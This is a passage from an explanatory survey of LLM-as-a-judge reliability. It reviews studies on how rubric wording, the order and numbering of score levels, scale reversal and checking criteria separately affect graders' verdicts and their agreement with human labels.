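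The benchmark also shows that subtracting repeat-run disagreement removes noise from the estimate but also removes much of the rewording's effect when the judge is noisy. If a judge calls an item unsafe 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, two of its verdicts will differ 52% of the time across the wordings and 48% of the time between repeat runs with the same wording. The excess is only 4 points, even though the rewording moved the rate of unsafe verdicts by 20. If a judge with no random variation changed 20% of its verdicts after the rewording, its excess would be 20 points.

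A judge can show a small loss even when its verdicts are unreliable. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 0.2 points on coherence, but it agreed with itself on just 63% of identical prompts. Llama-3-8B agreed with itself every time and lost 33.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret any result where self-agreement is below 90%. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness that sent it items in batches of 50, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its measured loss fell from 20.6 points to 12.4.

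Size didn't predict stability in Qwen3, the only model family with three sizes to compare (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The benchmark includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6-sol's stability is typical of its class.

Nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent. The researchers withdrew an earlier version after finding, among other faults, that one prompt reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a judge that followed both prompts correctly would have looked unstable. The published pairs are short enough for readers to check themselves. The benchmark doesn't test whether a judge's verdict changes when the meaning of its instructions does.

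### Effects on a benchmark's headline result

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found that rewording a judge's policy often changes the reported rate of harmful replies. The rate stays the same only if as many verdicts flip from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe. The study used one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark.

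The judge worked from 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether the judge had to check each claim in a reply separately or make one overall judgment, and in whether it was given the role of an expert or just the task. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Depending on the prompt, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, a difference of 24.2 points. Among prompts that differed only in wording, the rate varied by up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

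Zhang did not run any prompt twice, but random variation can't explain differences this large. If 6% of verdicts differed between identical runs, the harmful rate over 400 replies would typically vary by only about one point. Random variation affects a benchmark's headline rate less than a count of individual flips, because it mostly averages out. The pattern was also consistent, since in all four combinations the third wording gave the highest rate for five of the six models.

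It's less certain that the wordings were equivalent, since no annotators certified them. The first expert prompt calls the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the third calls it a "seasoned content safety specialist", which seem to mean the same thing. But the paper prints only the system prompts in full and describes the rest of each message in general terms, so readers can't check the complete wording.

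The effect was also concentrated in one kind of request. Harmful rates for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment didn't vary at all. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 6% to 18%. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 of those 12 points. A reply meets the definition of harm if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which is hard to apply to a copied poem or song. Wording may matter most where the written standard doesn't settle the case. If so, a clearer rule on copyright would help more than a carefully chosen prompt.

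The choice of prompt sometimes changed which model looked safer. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet swapped order between at least two prompts in 83.6% of the study's resampled datasets, but DeepSeek V3 ranked last under every prompt. The figures for individual models are somewhat uncertain, because the main results give GLM-5's range as 18.6 points and an appendix table gives it as 6.4. Zhang had no human labels, so he couldn't determine which prompt was most accurate.

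### Fixing the interpretation in advance

If a judge interprets the rubric afresh each time it grades, one remedy is to settle the interpretation beforehand. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a three-stage system. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist and a set of rules about evidence. The system then locks the result and gives it a digital fingerprint, so that any later edit is detectable and every answer is graded against the same text.

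In the second stage, the judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations from the answer. A program, not the judge, calculates the score. For a quality scored from 1 to S, it uses

Score = 1 + (S − 1) × (points awarded ÷ points available), rounded to a whole number

An essay that earns 8 of 10 points gets 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 on a six-level scale. The program also checks that each quotation appears word for word in the answer, and it caps the score if too few do. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the mark.

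The third stage, calibration, adjusts the scores so that their distribution matches that of human graders on a set of examples. The system agrees with human scores more closely than simpler methods do. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge when Hong and colleagues removed one stage at a time. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

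| Version | ASAP 2.0 (essays) | SummHF (summaries) | DREsS (English learners' essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without checks on quotations | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Without calibration | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Locking the rubric added 0.02 to 0.04, and calibration added far more, especially on ASAP 2.0. But calibration doesn't explain all of RULERS's advantage. In a separate comparison on the same essays, a judge that scored directly from the rubric reached 0.541 after calibration, while RULERS reached 0.708. On the summaries, CheckEval, an existing checklist method, did almost as well as RULERS once both were calibrated (0.389 against 0.398), so most of the benefit there may come from simply using a checklist.

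There is less evidence on stability. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original rubric, a paraphrase and a version with the score levels in reverse order. Agreement with human scores barely changed for RULERS, but it fell sharply under the reversed order for direct scoring and another method, AutoScore, most visibly on ASAP 2.0. The paper only charts average agreement. It doesn't report how many individual scores changed or how many would have changed in a repeat run, so RULERS's gain in stability can't be compared with the excess flips in the safety study.

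Locking also leaves one interpretation to chance, because a model has to write the checklist. When Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times, they got 20 items every time, but the items differed. For the summaries, the number of items that required a sentence-level quotation varied widely between conversions. After locking, scores are comparable with one another because every answer is graded against the same checklist. However, another team that starts from the same rubric may get a different checklist, and a misreading at that stage affects every grade. Someone who understands the rubric therefore needs to review the checklist before the system locks it. Reviewing 20 items is manageable, and far easier than checking how a judge interpreted the rubric in thousands of separate calls.

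When a rubric changes, calibration may pull new scores back towards the old distribution, because the adjustment comes from human scores given under the old rubric. A developer who makes a rubric stricter would need fresh human scores before using calibration again.

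## Do the order and numbering of score levels affect the grade?

A locked rubric still lists its score levels in some order and gives each one a number, but neither choice should affect the grade. An excellent answer should match the description of excellent work whether that description comes first or last, and whether its number is 5 or 1.

### Picking a score is a multiple-choice question

Position bias usually means favoring one of two answers because of where it appears. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge grading one answer at a time can also have position bias. A judge with a five-level rubric reads five descriptions and picks the one that fits best, so the score levels are the options of a multiple-choice question.

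Language models have known weaknesses with multiple-choice questions. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. The question was which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right option was flashlights and batteries. They rotated the four options so that each appeared once in each position. The model picked option A every time, so it was right in one of the four orderings.

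A model may favour an option because of its position in the list or because of its label, and *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) treats these as separate biases. They are hard to tell apart with an ordinary rubric because level 5 always comes last. A judge that gives too many 5s may favour the number or the last position, or it may be lenient.

### Rotating the score levels

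To isolate the effect of a level's place in the list, Xu and colleagues graded every item under ten orders of the same rubric. Five were rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five were rotations of the reverse. Each description kept its number, and each level appeared exactly twice in each place. A judge that gives an answer a 4 under every order therefore picks each place 20% of the time. The same is true of an answer that always gets a 1, so the mix of good and bad answers can't distort how often the judge picks each place.

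They tested six open-weight judges on 2,816 items from four datasets: MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench (replies to user prompts), HANNA (stories) and SummEval (news summaries). The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last places on the two datasets with human ratings.

| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
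| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B picked the score level listed last 31.4% of the time on SummEval, so at least 11% of its grades there would have to change to remove this preference. The preference was weaker on MT-Bench (26.2%) and Vicuna-Bench (25.1%). GPT-OSS-20B favored the level listed first. On a rubric that runs from 1 to 5, these preferences would raise Gemma's grades and lower GPT-OSS-20B's.

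Similar effects occur when models answer surveys. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples, and the models' average answers shifted toward later options by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such effects are generally modest in people.

Even rates don't prove that order has no effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows this for multiple-choice questions with rotated options:

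Unevenness over all items = (share of items whose answer changes with order) × (unevenness among those items)

Answers that get the same score in every order contribute 20% to each of the five places. Suppose order changes a judge's score on 40% of answers, and on those the judge picks the last place 30% of the time. The overall rate for the last place is then only 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. If the changes favoured no place, the overall rate would be 20%, even though order still changed 40% of the scores. GPT-OSS-120B's even rates could therefore mean that order rarely changes its scores, or that order changes them without favouring any place.

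The number of levels also matters. Xu and colleagues measured unevenness with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (all places chosen equally often) to 1 (always the same place). Five of the six judges did best with three or five levels and worse with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B had a V of 0.172, so it picked its favoured place about 59% of the time. On HANNA and SummEval, the only datasets in its nine-level figure, its V works out at about 0.147 with five levels and was 0.220 with nine, an increase of about 50%. Xu and colleagues write that its bias roughly doubles, but their five-level figure of 0.114 also includes datasets where its bias was weaker.

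Xu and colleagues didn't test the latest closed models, which may do better. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. But each of those questions has one right answer, whereas a decent essay might fit the descriptions of both a 3 and a 4. Order probably has more influence when two options fit almost equally well.

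### The order of the criteria

Xu and colleagues rotated the order of criteria in prompts that ask for scores on several at once, six for HANNA and four for SummEval. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference in score between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge's engagement scores were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below it when it came fourth.

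These prompts described no score levels, so rotating the levels of a rubric would not have removed the effect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would have removed it, because there would be no list of criteria to order. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software that does this by default. A six-criterion rubric then takes six calls instead of one.

### How often does the top-ranked answer change?

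Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt by their average score over the ten balanced orders, and again by their average score over ten runs with the levels in the usual order. The top-ranked answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

The comparison doesn't support their conclusion that order alone would give a reward model a different winner on about a quarter of prompts, because it compares an average over many orders with a single order, rather than one order with another. At temperature 0, the ten runs in the usual order return nearly the same whole number, so several of the four answers may tie for first place. Averaging over many orders gives scores such as 3.7 and 3.9, which break those ties. Some of the changes could therefore come from finer scores instead of bias. In fact,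 GPT-OSS-120B's top answer changed more often than Gemma-3-27B's on all three datasets, although GPT-OSS-120B had a much weaker preference for any position.

### Reversing the scale

Kim and colleagues tested the numbering by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent". The criteria stay the same, and a judge that considers an answer excellent should now return 1 instead of 5. To compare the two scores, the researchers convert the reversed one back:

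Converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

On a five-point scale this is 6 minus the score, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5 and matches the original.

Reversing the numbering tests invariance, because the quality of the answer and the meaning of each level stay the same. Unlike paraphrasing the rubric, it also catches a judge that ignores the scale. If the judge gives an excellent answer a 5 under both versions, the second 5 converts to a 1 on the original scale. Only a score of 3 is the same on both scales. A judge can still pass without reading the criteria, by noticing which end of the scale is good and grading by general taste.

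The table gives the results for six of the seven judges on SummEval. Even two normal runs can disagree, so the loss is their agreement minus the agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run.

| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
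| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B about four times as much as GPT-5.4. It lowered agreement by 0.169 for Gemma (0.977 − 0.808) and 0.043 for GPT-5.4 (0.862 − 0.819), although their agreement between normal and reversed runs was nearly equal, at 0.808 and 0.819. Gemma ranks sixth of the seven judges, but would rank second without the repeated run.

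Across five benchmarks, the loss was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02 in 30. On SummEval, the rank correlations between the judges' rankings of the summarisation systems under the original and reversed scales were between 0.82 and 0.96. If the judges had ignored the reversal, the correlations would have been near −1, so they followed it at least in part. Most of the disagreements were probably small shifts in score.

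An unfamiliar scale might also make a judge noisier. Kim and colleagues checked this by running the reversed rubric twice with GPT-4o-mini. The model agreed with itself on 86.6% of items under the reversed rubric and 90.2% under the normal one, but its grades under the two rubrics agreed on only 65.0%. Extra noise therefore explains little of the model's loss.

It's less clear that the numbers themselves are responsible. On BiGGen-Bench, whose rubrics describe all five levels, the researchers kept the numbers in order and moved the descriptions, so the description of excellent work changed both its number and its place in the list. A judge that favours the last place would grade inconsistently under this test even if the numbers had no effect on its grades. Gemma models strongly favoured the last place in Xu and colleagues' tests and showed large losses in this one, although the two sets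 of tests used different Gemma versions. A cleaner test would also reverse the order of the list, so that "1 = Excellent" comes last.

The losses were generally largest for broad qualities. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the most on coherence or relevance and the least on consistency (whether the source article supports the summary). Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check an answer against something external. They are right to present this only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected categories on BiGGen-Bench despite having fairly explicit criteria.

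If the prompt includes worked examples, the test has to reverse their scores too, as *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) does in a similar test with sentiment labels.

### Letters, Roman numerals and scored reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the study *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added an example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge that graded a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They then tested five judges on several changes to the scoring prompt. The table shows the flip rate on BiGGen-Bench relative to a rubric that lists levels 1 to 5 in order and includes no reference answer.

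| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters A to E | Roman numerals | Reference answer marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

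Li and colleagues did not subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the table overstates the effects by an unknown amount. Noise is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4o's changes, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed only about 6% of its scores when Kim and colleagues repeated a prompt on the same benchmark. But the missing baseline undermines the claim that stronger models are less biased, because their scores might just vary less between runs. Most of the changes were by a single point.

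A high flip rate is a sign of trouble only when the edit leaves the judge's information unchanged. The reference answer in the last column adds information, so it should change some of the judge's scores. These changes were generally for the better, as a reference answer marked 5 gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores.

References with lower marks were less helpful. When the prompt included an answer marked 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers a similar score. The mark may not be the whole cause, because Li and colleagues had models write a separate answer for each mark, so the text changed too. Changing only the mark on a single answer would isolate its effect. Until then, their advice to supply only a full-mark reference is sensible.

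Their advice on layout has weaker support. They recommend unconventional formats, such as listing levels from 5 to 1 or using letters, and warn that random orders make every judge less accurate. But on BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 with the standard rubric to 0.595 with a random order, the highest for any order or label they tried. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 improved all five judges on BiGGen-Bench but worsened four of the five on MT-Bench. A layout that works for one judge and dataset may well not work for another.

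The range of the scale can matter as well. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several ranges on six benchmarks and found that LLM judges agreed with people most closely on a scale of 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale of 0 to 10.

### What averaging costs and how much it helps

Telling a judge to ignore the order of the levels barely weakens its preference for particular positions. Xu and colleagues estimated the strength of that preference at 0.377 with the ordinary prompt, 0.373 with the instruction, and 0.347 when the judge checked the levels step by step. Worked examples at both ends of the scale helped more, reducing it to 0.249, but much of the preference remained.

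The usual remedy is to grade each answer under several orders and average the scores. A five-level rubric has 120 possible orders, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that the computation needed to try every order grows factorially with the number of options. Five rotations are enough to put each level in each position once.

Fewer than ten orders of the score levels may be enough. Using ten improved the judge's correlation with human scores, and Xu and colleagues measured how much of that improvement each method with fewer orders achieved.

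| Method | Calls per answer | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 0% |
| One fixed order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
| Three different orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five different orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten balanced orders | 10 | 100% |

The orders don't have to be balanced. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

Averaging over ten balanced orders improved agreement with people only modestly, beating ten runs of the fixed order in 8 of the 12 combinations, by at most 0.083. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging improves agreement only for strongly biased judges. That is slightly too strong, since the almost unbiased GPT-OSS-120B also gained a small but statistically significant 0.018 on SummEval.

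Finer scores probably explain part of the improvement. Averaging over ten different orders can produce a 3.7, while ten nearly identical runs at temperature 0 keep producing the same whole number. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the benefit of cancelling a bias from the benefit of a finer scale. Qwen3.5-9B's results suggest that a finer scale does help. Raising the temperature and averaging the varied scores increased its correlation with human scores on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31, even though its preference for certain positions didn't weaken.

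Removing a bias may also leave the correlation unchanged. If a judge's preference for the last place adds half a point to every answer, correcting it changes which answers reach a pass mark of 4 but not how they rank. Someone who uses fixed cut-offs may therefore benefit more from averaging than the correlations suggest.

Averaging over both directions of the scale takes two calls per answer. Compared with one normal run, it improved judges' agreement with human ratings in 13 of the 14 combinations of judge and benchmark that Kim and colleagues tested, by at most 0.040. It also raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations on benchmarks that compare two answers. Two normal runs are the fairer comparison because they also take two calls. In 20 such comparisons, mixing the directions never clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs. On RewardBench, for example, mixing gave Gemma-4-31B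 2.84 points more accuracy than two normal runs but only 0.19 more than two reversed runs, so most of the gain could have come from the reversed scale alone.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to shuffle the levels once per answer, as *Autorubric* does by default. This turns a bias into random error across answers but doesn't cancel it for each one. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off, accuracy changed by −0.4, −4.3 and +4.6 points for three judges. They ran each version only once, on 480 decisions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

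It's also possible to correct for favourite numbers without any extra grading calls. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask a model for random numbers and record how likely it is to produce each one. They then adjust the judge's probabilities for each score:

New log-weight of score y = old log-weight + λ × log(even probability ÷ probability of y as a "random" number)

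With five possible scores, an even split gives each a probability of 0.2. If the model outputs 4 with a probability of 0.4 when asked for a random number, the correction halves the weight of a 4 at λ = 1. The researchers chose λ using labelled examples. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

Its results varied by task. On summaries, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.344 to 0.380 when the random-number prompt included the grading task. On helpfulness, it rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, while an older correction method reached 0.156. The largest average gain was on sentence similarity, from 0.619 to 0.715, but most of that came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges gained about 0.02 on average.

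Developers who train their own judges could reward consistent answers across orders, as Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. That would move the extra computation from grading to training.

### What averaging can't repair

As in Uyar's test, averaging cancels a fixed preference for a position and leaves whatever weaker preference the model has. In the power-failure question, the remaining preference was for the right option, which had an average probability of 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. The model still picked A in every order, so averaging corrected the result without making the model better at reading the options.

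Averaging over orders therefore depends on the judge having some grasp of the material. Khan and colleagues found that averaging four orders raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 5.3 points with its original weights and by 12.6 points with 4-bit weights. With 3-bit weights, the model was guessing, and averaging only raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 26.0%. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. Khan and colleagues report that *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that averaging each order with its reverse makes answers more consistent partly by settling on the same wrong option.

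The weak preference that remains after averaging a judge's scores over different level orders may have little to do with the rubric. Suppose a rubric asks only for factual accuracy, but the judge gives higher scores to polished writing and also tends to choose the last level listed. Averaging over orders removes the second bias, so the scores measure polish more consistently. They may even correlate better with human scores if the human graders also liked polished writing. Swapping the rubric for a different one would still expose the problem.

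## How accurately do judges check an answer against each criterion?

A more common test than swapping the rubric is to leave it unchanged and compare the judge's verdicts with correct labels, one criterion at a time. Each benchmark item contains a task, an answer, one criterion, and a label for whether the answer meets it. The judge outputs yes or no, and its score is how often it matches the label.

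A judge's accuracy score is only as meaningful as the labels it is measured against. *RecurSE* (2026), which tests judges on HealthBench, counts a verdict as correct if it matches the strict majority of physicians, and excludes cases where the physicians tie. It also reports an all-correct rate, the share of answers on which the judge gets every criterion right. A high all-correct rate is much harder to achieve than high accuracy on single criteria. If each answer has ten criteria, a judge that is right on 90% of them, with independent errors, will get all ten right on only about 35% of answers.

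### A benchmark labelled mostly by other models

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 items on whether answers follow instructions. One criterion is that a list runs from the oldest publication to the newest, and another is that the model stays in character as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. People wrote or checked all the criteria. Nine open models wrote the answers, so the failures are real mistakes rather than planted ones.

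Models supplied the labels in three rounds. First, four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) checked all of an answer's criteria together, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four models agreed. The same four then checked each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the item joined the easy subset (2,034 items) with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' arguments and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed became the hard subset (1,452 items), and the researchers discarded the rest.

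The table shows balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in setting the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 | Third round |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9 | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | Third round |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | First two rounds |
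| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | First two rounds |

Pan, Lin and colleagues stress that GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, scored only 55.97% on the hard subset. This score doesn't reflect its accuracy on all criteria, because both subsets contain only criteria on which four judges disagreed. Together they hold about 17% of the 20,685 criteria the researchers started with.

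The selection is particularly unfair to the judges from the first two rounds. An item counts as hard only if they disagreed about it, so at least one of the four was wrong on every hard item. Their average accuracy on the subset when the researchers built it was therefore at most 75%, however accurate they are on ordinary criteria.

The top scores are also hard to interpret. Two people labelled a sample of 160 items and agreed with the benchmark on 85.0% of them. If the other 15% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 85%, which is roughly what o3 and Gemini 3 Pro got. The hard subset may therefore not be able to show whether newer judges are better. o3 also has an advantage because it approved every hard label itself. DeepSeek-R1 approved them all too, but scored only 73.6% when it judged without reading the other models' arguments.

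### Which kinds of criteria cause trouble

Pan, Lin and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 types in four groups (content, form, quality and style) and compared four judges on them. They found that most judges do badly on five types: staying on topic, format, general quality, completing the task, and keeping to a persona. All of these except format leave a lot to interpretation, so the label used to score the judge is as doubtful as the judge's verdict.

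The differences between types of criteria are mostly small, and the paper exaggerates some of them by comparing each type with its own group. It calls format criteria consistently difficult, but o3-mini judged 84.9% of them correctly, compared with 81.4% of all criteria. Form criteria were difficult mainly for GPT-4o, which judged only 61.3% of those about the order of items correctly. The reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.3% and 94.7% on the same criteria. One would expect reasoning models to do better here because checking an order takes several steps.

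### Human labels for research reports and coding agents

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark labelled by people, which avoids the problem of testing models against labels made by models. It has 2,458 items, of which 1,615 concern long research reports written by AI and 843 concern records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

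The annotators followed written rules on what counts as meeting a criterion. Equivalent wording counts unless the criterion demands an exact term, but an agent's plan to do something doesn't count as doing it. An answer fails a criterion if it misses any required part or if there isn't enough evidence that it passes. The researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as too ambiguous to label, such as one that asked for the most up-to-date information without specifying a date.

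| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

These scores are again balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria. The best models come close to the human annotators, even though the comparison favours the humans, because wherever the two groups of annotators agreed, their verdict became the label. On coding, GPT-5.4 beat one of the two groups, which scored 86.2. The coding records are about seven times as long as the reports, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns.

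Most of the errors that Peng and colleagues read were of two kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The same model could be too strict on one kind of task and too lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents, often treating a rule as broken when the situation it covered never came up, but lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the opposite.

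Some of this strictness and leniency may come from the prompts. The coding prompt defined success as clearly following a requirement and failure as clearly violating it, or not following it when it should apply. It didn't cover rules that never applied or cases where the evidence was inconclusive. The annotators had explicit instructions to fail any item that lacked positive evidence. A judge without those instructions will disagree with the annotators on such cases even if it reads everything correctly.

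Accuracy was lower in another recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which tested three newer but cheaper models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on yes-or-no criteria with human labels. The models were right on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria and 76% to 79% of criteria for chemistry answers. Criterion-level accuracy therefore depends heavily on the material and the labels, and a judge's accuracy on one benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy in another setting.

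### One criterion at a time or all together?

A judge can check a whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Pan, Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their items, with and without asking the judge to write its reasons before the verdict.

| Judge and subset | All together, no reasons | All together, reasons first | Separately, no reasons | Separately, reasons first |
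|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, easy | 69.1 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, easy | 66.0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1, hard | 50.5 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hard | 49.0 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 62.8 |

When judges gave reasons, checking criteria separately raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points on the easy subset but by only 4 to 5 on the hard one. At least part of this difference arises because the easy subset consists of items on which four judges disagreed when they checked all the criteria together but agreed when they checked them separately. The verdicts they agreed on became the labels. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score of 95.7 largely measures how consistently it repeats its own verdicts. The gains on the hard subset are a more reliable estimate of how much checking criteria separately helps.

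Other tests also favour checking each criterion in a separate call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that checking the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against labels from a vote of three stronger models. Checking them together also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, pass more criteria, especially those in the first part of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Peng and colleagues, using human labels, found small and mixed effects on research reports. On coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points.

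Judging each criterion in a separate call may raise the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only 1.2 to 1.8, because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. The texts being judged were short, however. With a coding record of 50,000 tokens, most of the cost would come from resending the record for each criterion. Some providers charge less for an opening that is identical across requests, so putting the record first and the criterion last can lower the cost.

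Writing reasons first also helped on the hard subset, by 7 to 12 points with separate calls. But the small judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* often did better when it gave its verdict before its critique. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it. The paper suggests that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique may make a wrong verdict more likely.

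### Stricter and more flexible prompts

Peng and colleagues also told judges either to accept equivalent wording (the flexible prompt) or to pass only answers that met the criterion explicitly and completely (the strict prompt). The table shows how many points each prompt added or removed on coding records, with the strongest judge first.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
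| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The paper concludes that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but the strongest of the six judges lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt, more than GPT-OSS-120B gained. The main difference is that the strict prompt helped the weaker judges, presumably because they had been too lenient.

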